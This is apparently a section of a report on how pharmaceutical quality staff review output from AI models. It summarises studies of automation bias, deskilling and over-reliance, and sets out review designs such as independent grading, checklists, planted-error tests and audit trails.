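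Reviewers also rarely learn which of their approvals were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that matters. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for a particular answer. In the early conversations, the model was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

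When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they later trusted the reliable model 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the unreliable model persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the reliable one 38 percent, so they had not learned which to trust. Reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

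The participants in the first experiment were psychology undergraduates answering hard two-option questions, of which similar students had got only 47 percent right. An experienced quality reviewer knows much more about deviations and could catch some errors without feedback. But if the reviewer signs a grade that is too low, the shorter investigation that follows is unlikely to reveal the mistake, and the reviewer will count the summary as another one the assistant got right.

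### Professionals who received wrong advice from language models

The experiment closest to using a retrieval assistant in a quality department comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

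That average combines two opposite effects. According to the published counts, the system was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. The physicians had 48 of those right (52 percent) before they saw its answer, but only 31 (34 percent) afterwards. In the other 644 decisions, where the system was right, their correct decisions rose from 473 (73 percent) to 577 (90 percent). The system helped overall because it was right about seven times as often as it was wrong.

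Physicians were less likely to reject the system's wrong answers when they thought a cited source supported them. In 48 decisions, the physician's own answer was right and the system's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the citations that looked supportive were not assigned at random. A physician who was already inclined to accept the system's answer may have read the sources more generously.

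This may explain an apparent conflict with earlier research. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which showing sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers. The dermatologists also rejected wrong answers when they could see that the sources did not support those answers. Sources give little protection when they seem to support the wrong answer. For example, a reviewer who opens a superseded press instruction and finds the assistant's limit of 72 revolutions per minute would be reassured.

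Suppose the reviewer with 50 summaries a day sees ten wrong ones in a week and would have judged all ten correctly alone. At the dermatologists' rates, the reviewer would accept fewer than one of the ten if none of the citations seemed to support the error, and six or seven if they all did. A real week would include both kinds of error, and a quality reviewer's rates could be quite different.

Training people to use AI does not fully prevent over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those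 physicians averaged 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the other group. The difference was probably larger on the three cases with errors, because the averages cover all six.

About 70 percent of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect.

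| Study | Participants | Accuracy without advice | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists; simulated AI | Not reported there | 80–82% | 20–46%, depending on experience |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology physicians | 73% on questions the system got right; 52% on those it got wrong | 90% | 34% |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians with AI training | No such group | 85% | 73%, with errors in half the cases |
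| Shaw and Nave | People solving reasoning problems | 46% | 71% | 31% |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable, because the tasks differed in difficulty and the researchers scored them differently. The systems tested were also wrong much more often than a firm would accept in a working assistant: in 12 of 40 suggestions in the mammography study, three of six cases in Pakistan and one in eight decisions in dermatology. None of these experiments shows how people behave after months of using a system that is rarely wrong.

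### How far the results apply to quality staff

There is little direct evidence about quality staff who review text from language models. Papers on the subject more often recommend human review than measure it. For example, *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a "supervisory mode" for batch release and deviation management, in which AI recommends and a person decides. A firm can't tell from this description how many wrong recommendations that person will accept.

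The closest experiment took place in a Siemens electronics factory, with an image-recognition system instead of a language model. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had the workers on one shift each inspect 200 product images for defects, 9,600 assessments in total. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless product and the AI's quality score, and some also saw a heat map of where the AI had located a possible defect.

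Workers who had only the score accepted 14 percent of the AI's wrong predictions and overruled 6.5 percent of its correct ones. If the AI was right about 190 of the 200 images, a typical worker would have wrongly overruled about 12 correct predictions and accepted one or two wrong ones, so distrust of the AI probably caused more of this group's mistakes than trust in it. These workers averaged 88.6 percent on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to good and defective products, while the AI alone scored 95.6 percent.

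*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) also found little over-reliance in a fault-detection task with an unreliable AI. These two experiments do not show that factory staff are naturally sceptical. When Senoner and colleagues gave the same kind of score to US radiologists looking for lung lesions, the radiologists overruled only 58 percent of wrong predictions. The factory workers took about five seconds to decide and could compare each product with a picture of a correct one, which the radiologists did not have.

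Grading a deviation is more like the radiologists' task, because the reviewer rarely has a correct version to compare with the summary, and the relevant facts may be in three systems. Checking a quoted speed limit against the current instructions is more like the factory task, provided the reviewer opens the right document. The same person could therefore be good at catching wrong numbers but poor at catching wrong grades.

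Other differences make it hard to predict how large the effect would be. Quality staff have years of practice in asking for evidence, which may make them more sceptical than physicians. They also know that an inspector might read what they sign, whereas the participants in these experiments risked nothing. On the other hand, the dermatologists answered only 16 questions, while a reviewer might check 50 a day for months. The dermatologists also recorded their own answers before they saw the system's, whereas a reviewer who reads the assistant's summary first may never form a separate opinion.

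Quality reviewers will probably accept some errors they would have caught without the assistant, and more often when the errors are hard to check. A firm should not use a figure from dermatology, such as 35 percent, in a risk assessment.

### Loss of skill, and staff who never acquire it

Reviewers can also lose the ability to judge the assistant's work. Writing a deviation summary requires someone to read the log, decide which facts matter and notice when two of them conflict, but a reviewer can approve a finished summary without doing most of that. At 50 a day, a reviewer would approve about 11,000 summaries in a working year of 220 days and might not write any.

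Deskilling of this kind would be slow and hard for those affected to notice. In the first month, a reviewer who had investigated a similar case would notice that a summary doesn't mention the settings file. Three years later, with the equipment changed and the reviewer's experience out of date, the same omission would look normal.

The strongest warning comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI. In procedures done without AI, the doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 percent before the introduction to 22.4 percent after it. The study was observational, so other things may also have changed, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from investigating a deviation.

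Much of the other evidence is weaker. Seethamraju and Hecimovic's qualitative study of deskilling, complacency and the "illusion of competence" in audit firms found that the firms were preparing for these risks, partly by giving early-career auditors more training. This shows that the firms take the problem seriously, but doesn't measure how large it is. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* notes that warnings about trainees rest partly on viewpoint and survey papers.

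Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, however, describes a randomised experiment with about 100 upper-level law students, some of whom used AI to help synthesise legal materials. When all the students then wrote an analysis without AI, those who had used it earlier did better. The researchers suggest that AI had given them a stronger foundation. But when all the students used AI to revise their memos, some of the strongest drafts got worse.

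This is good evidence that using an assistant doesn't automatically weaken independent reasoning. It is less relevant to a reviewer who only approves the assistant's answers, because the students did the later analysis themselves, within a single exercise, and had already spent years learning to reason about law without AI.

New staff may not have that background. A graduate who joins a quality department in 2027 could spend years approving the assistant's grades without ever having graded a deviation from the original records. They would have no judgment of their own to override, so this would not strictly be automation bias, and telling them to be more careful would not help. At Purolea, nobody seems to have known enough to notice that process validation was missing.

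Firms also have an incentive to give the assistant to the people least able to judge its answers. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital diagnosed five cases each, first alone and then with a model's suggestions and reasoning. The suggestions significantly improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but did not significantly help specialists. When the model missed the correct diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve or did worse. A manager who looked only at the average gain would give the assistant to junior staff first. But in the mammography study, wrong suggestions misled the least experienced readers most.

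Experienced staff will retire, and the people who replace them as senior reviewers will have learned the job with the assistant. A plant might not notice the loss of skill for years, because the assistant would keep producing good summaries of ordinary deviations. The gap would appear when a deviation was unusual, or when the assistant was unavailable and someone had to write the summary from the log.

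### Staff who reject good advice

Some professionals rely on a model too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial with 50 US physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with a language model scored a median of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so most of its potential benefit never reached the final answers.

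Auditors can reject good advice for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Gies Business (2026) describes research in which auditors who felt AI threatened the value of their skills defensively discounted high-quality advice based on AI-generated content. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that auditors were less likely to follow up warning signs from data tests they had not helped develop. A quality department might react the same way to an assistant chosen by head office. If the assistant correctly links a speed deviation to an earlier one and the investigator dismisses the link, the wrong settings file stays in use.

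Heavy editing is harder to interpret. In hospital pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, staff used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Staff may have been too suspicious of the drafts, or the drafts may have needed the edits.

Some people also appear to resist wrong advice better than others. In the mammography study, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who scored high on enjoyment of hard thinking resisted persuasion best, and feedback on the right answers made a large difference. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training can't prevent the bias. They may be right that it can't eliminate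 the bias, but these results suggest that training might reduce it.

Firms should not assume that reviewers who often override the assistant can tell when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice in 75 percent of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5 percent of all trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Changing the interface made participants more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. They followed 77 percent of its correct advice, up from 68 percent, but rejected only 35 percent of its wrong advice, down from 44 percent.

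A reviewer who sends back 15 of the 50 summaries looks conscientious, even if they picked the 15 at random. A random 15 would include, on average, 0.6 of the two wrong summaries, and the investigators would have to rewrite at least 13 sound ones.

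## Designing a review that catches errors

A firm can judge a review by how many errors get past it. That number depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how well people check its answers, so the firm needs to estimate both.

### Errors that escape review

The formula used earlier for later checks also works for a single reviewer:

errors that escape = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

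The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. If an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 2 percent of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong ones, then 8 of the 20 wrong answers get past the reviewer. If a better model gets only 0.5 percent of 1,000 answers wrong, but the reviewer grows less attentive and catches 30 percent of the wrong ones, then on average 3.5 of the 5 wrong answers get past the reviewer.

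| Error rate | Detection rate | Errors that escape per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 8 |
| 1% | 60% | 4 |
| 1% | 20% | 8 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 3.5 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 5 |

If the error rate falls from 2 to 0.5 percent, fewer errors escape review than before, even if the reviewer stops catching any. If it falls only to 1 percent, as many errors escape as before once the reviewer's detection rate drops to 20 percent, and more escape if detection drops further.

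A firm with very good reviewers has more to lose from the upgrade. If they catch 90 percent of errors at the 2 percent rate, they miss 2. With the better model and 30 percent detection, they would miss 3.5. The firm would gain only if detection stayed above 60 percent.

The formula counts a wrong date and a dangerously low deviation grade as one error each, so a firm should run it separately for each kind of error. The firm should also expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves, even if they check as carefully as before, because a better model probably makes fewer obvious mistakes and the errors that remain are harder to spot.

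### The reviewer's place in draft Annex 22

Two clauses of the PIC/S draft treat the reviewer as part of the process a firm must control. Under clause 3.3, if a model informs a person's decision and the firm has tested the model less than it otherwise would, the firm should state the person's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use. It should also monitor that person's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the firm should keep records of this work, and may need to review or test every output according to a procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the firm tested the model.

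Bhandari, in Pharmaceutical Online, reads the two clauses as letting a firm test the model less if it documents and monitors the reviewer more. He considers the reviewer harder to document and monitor, because most teams have far more practice testing software than showing that someone reviews consistently. The formula supports this view, because a firm that tests less knows less about the error rate and so depends more on the detection rate, which few firms have measured.

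People who inspect vials by eye commonly have to pass tests on sets of vials with known defects. A firm could test its document reviewers in a similar way.

The clauses would be optional for a firm that uses a language model for non-critical work, though ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?* presents them as applying to such work. The final version could also change the reviewer's role. For its June 2026 workshop, EMA asked experts how much human oversight, and in what form, firms would still need with guardrails in place.

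### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Clause 9.2 covers models that predict or classify, such as one that grades deviations. Under the clause, the firm should set a threshold so that the model classifies only when suitable, and should consider having it mark an outcome as "undecided" when its confidence score is very low. The clause doesn't specify what happens to an undecided case. Bhandari interprets the threshold as a way to determine which cases go to a person, which is its obvious use.

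A language model's confidence can mean either the probability it assigns to a particular grade or a statement such as "I am 95 percent confident", which it generates in the same way as the rest of its answer. Neither accounts for facts the assistant never received. If the search returns the superseded press instruction, the assistant's confidence that the limit is 72 can be high because that document gives it as the limit.

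*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same weakness in AI judges, models that grade another system's output. Sending uncertain cases to a specialist works only if the first model recognises which cases are uncertain. The paper therefore recommends that people also review a random sample of the cases the model did not flag.

Suppose an assistant grades 1,000 deviations and gets 20 wrong, and the 100 grades with the lowest confidence include 12 of those 20. A reviewer who checks only those 100 will miss the other 8 errors, even if they catch all 12. If the firm looks only at the same 100 grades to judge the review, it will find no missed errors and may think the process is flawless.

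In its comments on the draft, ISPE named the Brier score as a way to measure a model's confidence. This is the average squared difference between the probability the model gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the grade was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is useful, but a decent one does not show that the model can identify its own mistakes. A model that gives every grade a probability of 0.9 and is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.09, where 0 is perfect, yet its confidence is the same for right and wrong grades. Before using a confidence threshold, a firm should check whether the model gives wrong grades lower confidence.

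### Judging before seeing the answer

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to make the reviewer use the evidence to grade the deviation before the software shows the assistant's proposal. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) traces the technique to Buçinca and colleagues (2021).

The evidence on forcing functions is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), they reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when people made one-off decisions. But three forcing functions failed to reduce bias in an experiment where 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They failed particularly with people who don't enjoy hard thinking.

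In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 US physicians to see an AI's opinion on written cases either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85 percent and those who saw it second scored 82 percent, not a significant difference. Without AI, physicians scored 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the other group. This is evidence against the idea that judging first raises average scores, but the researchers did not separately report how each group did when the AI was wrong, which is when the order should matter most.

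Physicians in the trial's second group pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but in 48 percent of a sample of these cases its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A reviewer who types "I think this is minor, do you agree?" is therefore likely to get a weaker second opinion. The software should record the reviewer's grade and the AI's grade separately before showing them together.

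People who answer before seeing the assistant's proposal can still change a right answer to a wrong one. The dermatology physicians described earlier all answered alone first, and the system's wrong answers still lowered their accuracy. A firm could require a reviewer who lowers a grade after seeing the assistant's proposal to write down what fact, other than the assistant's grade, changed their mind. This rule is untested, but it would take little effort and give an auditor a record to examine.

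*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a more independent form of review, in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, also working without the AI's advice, breaks the tie. In simulations using more than 41,000 existing human judgments from 10 datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, this arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

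The tiebreaker arrangement improved average accuracy because the AI was right 77 percent of the time and tiebreakers often confirmed its correct answers. When the AI was wrong, tiebreakers rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time, and the arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than having the AI give advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone.

A quality department should therefore copy the independent judgments but not the majority vote. If the reviewer grades a deviation as major and the assistant proposes minor, the higher grade can stand until someone settles the disagreement from the evidence. This takes considerable staff time. In the simulations, a second person had to step in for 22 to 49 percent of cases, which would be 11 to 25 of the 50 daily summaries in the earlier example. Deviation grades might produce fewer disagreements, but a firm should test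 this in a trial before it promises to save time.

### Opening the cited source

Checking a source helps most when it is quick. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A link that opens the approved press instruction at the right page meets that condition, but a busy reviewer given a list of six documents with no page numbers may accept the answer without checking it.

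The reviewer also has to look for evidence that would expose a fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for such evidence. Just opening the source is a generic check. In a better procedure, the reviewer opens the document from the document system, not from the assistant's extracted text, confirms the product, version and status, and reads past the quoted sentence in case an exception follows.

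None of this will find information that an answer leaves out. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a clinical team rated AI summaries of 62 patient charts. The team gave 85 percent of the summaries high marks for citing sources, but gave 45 percent poor marks for omissions.

### A checklist of requirements

To find omissions, a reviewer needs a list, made independently of the assistant's draft, of what the draft should contain. For a tablet press that has run outside its limits, the list might include a deviation record, separation of the affected tablets, a check of the loaded settings and the name of whoever may approve the restart. The reviewer fills in the list from the procedures and records before reading the draft, then notes where the draft covers each item.

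Giving reviewers a checklist may achieve little on its own. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* reports two randomised trials covering 421 manuscripts submitted to journals. Asking peer reviewers to check whether authors had adequately reported particular items did not make the published articles more complete. The trials measured the final articles, so reviewers may have noticed gaps that authors left unfilled. A quality reviewer has more power, because they can withhold approval until someone fills the gap, but the result is still a reason not to assume that adding a checklist to a form is enough.

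How people use the list probably matters more. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a test of eight designs of AI judge, which had to tell a complete clinical note from the same note with one fact removed. The judges did little better than chance, even when told to check completeness. Their performance partly recovered only when they checked each fact in the transcript against the note, one at a time. The reason seems likely to apply to human reviewers too. A reviewer can answer "Is this complete?" from an overall impression, but has to find the relevant passage to answer "Where does it cover separating the tablets?"

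A checklist can't contain a requirement or a cause that nobody anticipated. The settings file in the tablet-press case would not have been on a list written before anyone knew the file could be wrong. In Pharmaceutical Online's *When To Trust And When To Verify AI-Enabled Validation Systems*, the interviewer points out that ICH Q9(R1), the international guideline on quality risk management, favours critical thinking over checklists. A checklist can still leave room for critical thinking if it is short and ends with an open question, such as what else could explain the same facts. The reviewer would have to answer in words, because a tick wouldn't show that they had considered the question.

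### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60 percent of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. Of the 20 wrong answers in the first example, about 3 would get past both reviewers, compared with 8 for a single reviewer.

Two reviewers' misses are usually related. If 12 of the 20 errors are visible in the documents both reviewers receive, and the other 8 concern a fact missing from those documents, then once the first reviewer catches all 12, the second has no way to find the rest. A second reviewer helps most when they start from different material, such as the press log instead of the assistant's summary of it, or have different knowledge, as a production engineer and a quality specialist do.

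A firm might use another language model as the second reviewer, since it is cheap and doesn't get tired. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) found that different models caught surprisingly different errors in research papers, which favours combining them. In Abou Mrad and colleagues' assessment of advice on children's health, however, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. When asked for a pass or fail, they passed 89 to 100 percent of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

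An automated reviewer may also find errors that people miss. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2 percent of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 percent of the same notes. It is hard to know who was right, since ten clinicians in a related study agreed only weakly on whether the automated reviewer's warnings were genuine. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that in another audit, changing only the automated judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3 to 79 percent.

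A second model is best used to flag altered facts for a person to check, because model judges detect changes much better than omissions. The person's review should be no shorter when the model flags nothing. Shortening it would replace a reviewer with a tool that is weakest at finding missing material, which people also struggle to find.

### Limits on volume

There seems to be no tested limit on how many AI-drafted quality documents a person can review in a day. A firm has to work out its own limit by timing proper reviews.

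When more summaries arrive than a reviewer can fully check, spending the same few minutes on each is a poor response. Suppose a full check takes 20 minutes and catches 80 percent of errors, while a quick one takes 5 minutes and catches 30 percent. In an eight-hour day with 50 summaries, a reviewer could fully check 15 and quickly check 35. If the errors are spread evenly, this catches 45 percent of them. If the firm can rank the summaries so that the 15 include three quarters of the errors, it catches about 68 percent. These rates are invented, but they show how much the choice of the 15 matters. Unexplained causes and unfamiliar equipment are probably better grounds for choosing than the assistant's confidence.

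A more accurate assistant does not necessarily need less review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. A firm choosing between two assistants should therefore compare the review time each needs as well as their accuracy.

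### Sampling

Checking a random sample of answers is a good way to estimate the error rate but a weak way to stop errors. If 1,000 answers contain 20 errors, a reviewer who checks 100 of the answers and catches 60 percent of the errors in them will stop about one error. Sampling alone is suitable only where the firm can tolerate the errors in the answers it leaves unchecked.

Random sampling is more useful as a second check on answers that reviewers have already approved. In the first example, the reviewer stops 12 wrong answers and approves 988, of which 8 are wrong. An auditor who picks 100 of the approved answers at random has about a 42 percent chance of seeing none of the 8, even if the auditor never misses an error. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 is therefore poor evidence that the review works. If the auditor sampled 300 answers and found no errors, the firm could be about 95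 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of approved answers are wrong.

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that auditors work without seeing the AI judge's verdict, and that they also sample cases where the judge and the clinician agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. A firm should likewise hide the first reviewer's decision from the auditor. Sampling individual documents will not reliably find faults that show up only when someone compares many outputs, such as one site's deviations always getting low grades.

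### Planted errors

A firm can directly measure how well its reviewers detect errors by putting known errors into some drafts and counting how many they catch. Measuring this by sampling takes more work, because real errors are rare and nobody knows how many there are.

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, a detection rate of 75 percent. With so few errors, luck plays a large part. The Wilson method gives a 95 percent interval for the true rate:

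(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.75, n is 40 and z is 1.96, which gives a range of about 60 to 86 percent. If the assistant produces 20 wrong answers in every 1,000, between about 3 and 8 of them would get past reviewers. If reviewers caught 120 of 160 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 68 to 81 percent. A firm that plants 40 errors every quarter should therefore not praise or blame anyone because the catch rate moved between 75 and 70 percent.

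The total can also hide large differences between reviewers or between types of error. Four reviewers who each received 10 errors might have caught 10, 10, 8 and 2, which would call for a conversation with the fourth about their training or workload. Or the reviewers might have caught all 20 wrong numbers but only 10 of the 20 omissions, which would call for a checklist.

The planted errors have to be as hard to catch as real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* describes a test that used 100 errors inserted into research papers, 10 in each. The first attempts were so basic that leading models caught them easily. Making good errors also required deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated a key measure. A factory could do the same by removing the line about the settings file from a deviation summary.

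The test should include correct drafts as well as drafts with planted errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used both kinds of draft and counted unnecessary rejections as well as missed errors.

Errors planted to test reviewers must never become part of a real record. It is safest to use copies of closed deviations in a separate system, though reviewers may then realise it is a test and try harder than usual. If the firm mixes test drafts into the normal queue, someone must track each one, and the software must prevent anyone from approving it for use. Reviewers should know that the firm does this, but not when. Finding errors more often may also help keep reviewers alert, although that benefit is unproven for this kind of work.

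### What a reviewer must know and be free to do

A reviewer needs to know the process well enough to notice when a true statement doesn't apply to it. They also need to know what the document should contain, where to find the current procedures, and what mistakes the assistant they review tends to make. General training in AI doesn't replace any of this knowledge.

Small studies suggest that experience helps reviewers catch errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-written drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked on that draft removed the false entry, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, those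 at a higher level of training had much lower odds of automation bias. One false entry and 20 trainees are too little evidence to set a minimum number of years for a reviewer. Testing reviewers with planted errors would be a fairer way to decide who is ready, and it would apply equally to senior reviewers whose knowledge is out of date.

Clause 2.1 of the PIC/S draft calls for adequate qualifications, defined responsibilities and an appropriate level of access. Access matters because a reviewer who can't open the press log can't check the assistant's account of it. The draft doesn't address whether the reviewer is free to reject an output.

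A reviewer can have the legal authority to reject a draft and still be discouraged from using it. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a form with ten fields, tired reviewers will approve. They will also approve if managers count documents approved per day, or if every rejection leads to a call from production asking why the batch is late. A firm can reduce this pressure by counting completed reviews whatever the outcome and by making both decisions equally quick to record. Disputes with production should go to a quality manager, not back to the reviewer.

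Reviewers also need to be able to record "I can't tell". Without that option, a reviewer who has run out of time or lacks a document must choose between approving an answer they doubt and rejecting one that may be right. Reviewers should not be penalized for a mistaken rejection unless it is part of a clear pattern, because a reviewer who gets into trouble for false alarms will be slower to report a real error.

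### When a human check makes a strong system worse

Much of the research comparing people, AI and the two together suggests that adding a person often doesn't improve the result, although all these designs are based on the assumption that it does.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) made the largest current comparison in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in studies that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, equivalent to 3.5 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10. An earlier analysis by the same three researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a loss of 0.23 standard deviations.

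In one example from that earlier analysis, cited in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. People were much more accurate with the AI than without it, but still slightly less accurate than the AI alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone also had the highest average score, 87 percent, though its lead over the physicians who used it was not statistically significant.

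Review can add more errors than it removes. Of 1,000 answers with a 2 percent error rate, a reviewer with 60 percent detection corrects 12. If the same reviewer also changes more than 12 of the 980 correct answers to wrong ones, the firm ends up with more errors. With the better model and the less attentive reviewer, the reviewer corrects 1.5 errors on average, so spoiling two of the 995 correct answers does net harm. In the Siemens experiment, workers who saw only a quality score overruled 6.5 percent of the AI's correct predictions. At the 2 percent error rate, that would be about 64 of the 980 correct answers.

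This objection is strong and will get stronger as models improve, but it applies mainly to reviewers who replace the assistant's answer with their own. A reviewer who can only approve a draft, or send it back with a reason and the evidence, spoils far fewer correct answers. A mistaken rejection then takes up time and annoys the investigator, but the correct answer is lost only if the next person also gets it wrong. That is a good reason to separate reviewing from rewriting, and to have someone else check any answer the reviewer has changed.

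The averages also cover very different situations. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the earlier analysis found that people and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses came in decision tasks, while people and AI did better together at creating content. Grading a deviation is a decision and drafting a procedure is closer to creating content, so the objection applies more strongly to reviewing grades than to reviewing procedures.

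Whether the assistant or the reviewer is stronger depends on what each one knows. An assistant may be better than every reviewer at applying the definitions of minor and major to a written description, but it can't outperform someone who walked to the press and saw another product's settings on the screen, unless that person records what they saw. Most of the experiments removed this advantage by giving people and AI the same written case or image. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks.

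Some evidence from more realistic work favours human review. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, though drafts with so many errors give a reviewer plenty to find. *GUIDE* (2026) tested a system that helps update clinical guidelines. When the researchers removed the human expert and two AI helpers together, the accuracy of the extracted data fell from 98 to 85 percent and omissions rose from 2 to 15 percent, so the expert's own contribution is unknown.

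Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. They call this finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways too, but it fits what a quality department needs. The assistant could compare every number in a draft with the source, while the person inspects the equipment, looks for missing facts and decides what the evidence means for the batch. If the person also rechecked the numbers, they would spend time on the part they are least likely to improve.

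For some narrow tasks, a firm may still find that human review adds more errors than it removes. Suppose an assistant sorts 1,000 old deviations by type of cause and gets 10 wrong. Reviewers correct 6 of those but wrongly change 15 correct labels, leaving 19 errors instead of 10. If a few wrong labels would do little harm, the firm should check a random sample instead of editing the labels one by one. It should not take this approach with batch decisions, because the law requires a person's judgment and the assistant may not have been given the fact that matters.

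## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed

People may question a batch decision long after those involved have forgotten the details. In the tablet-press case, a patient complaint might arrive 18 months later, and an inspector might ask how the firm settled on the cause of the deviation. By then the reviewer may have left, the procedures will probably have new versions, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model. The inspector will have to rely on what the firm wrote down at the time. Current US and EU rules on electronic records predate today's assistants and cover the reviewer's part in a decision better than the assistant's.

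### Audit trails and signatures in the United States

The FDA's rules on electronic records and signatures are in eCFR's *Part 11* (1997). They apply to electronic records required by another FDA regulation, often called a predicate rule. For example, the drug regulations require a written record of a deviation investigation, so Part 11 applies to that record if the firm keeps it on a computer.

The computer must generate an audit trail, a secure log of the date and time of every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. If an investigator lowers a grade from major to minor, an inspector should still be able to see "major". The firm must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record itself.

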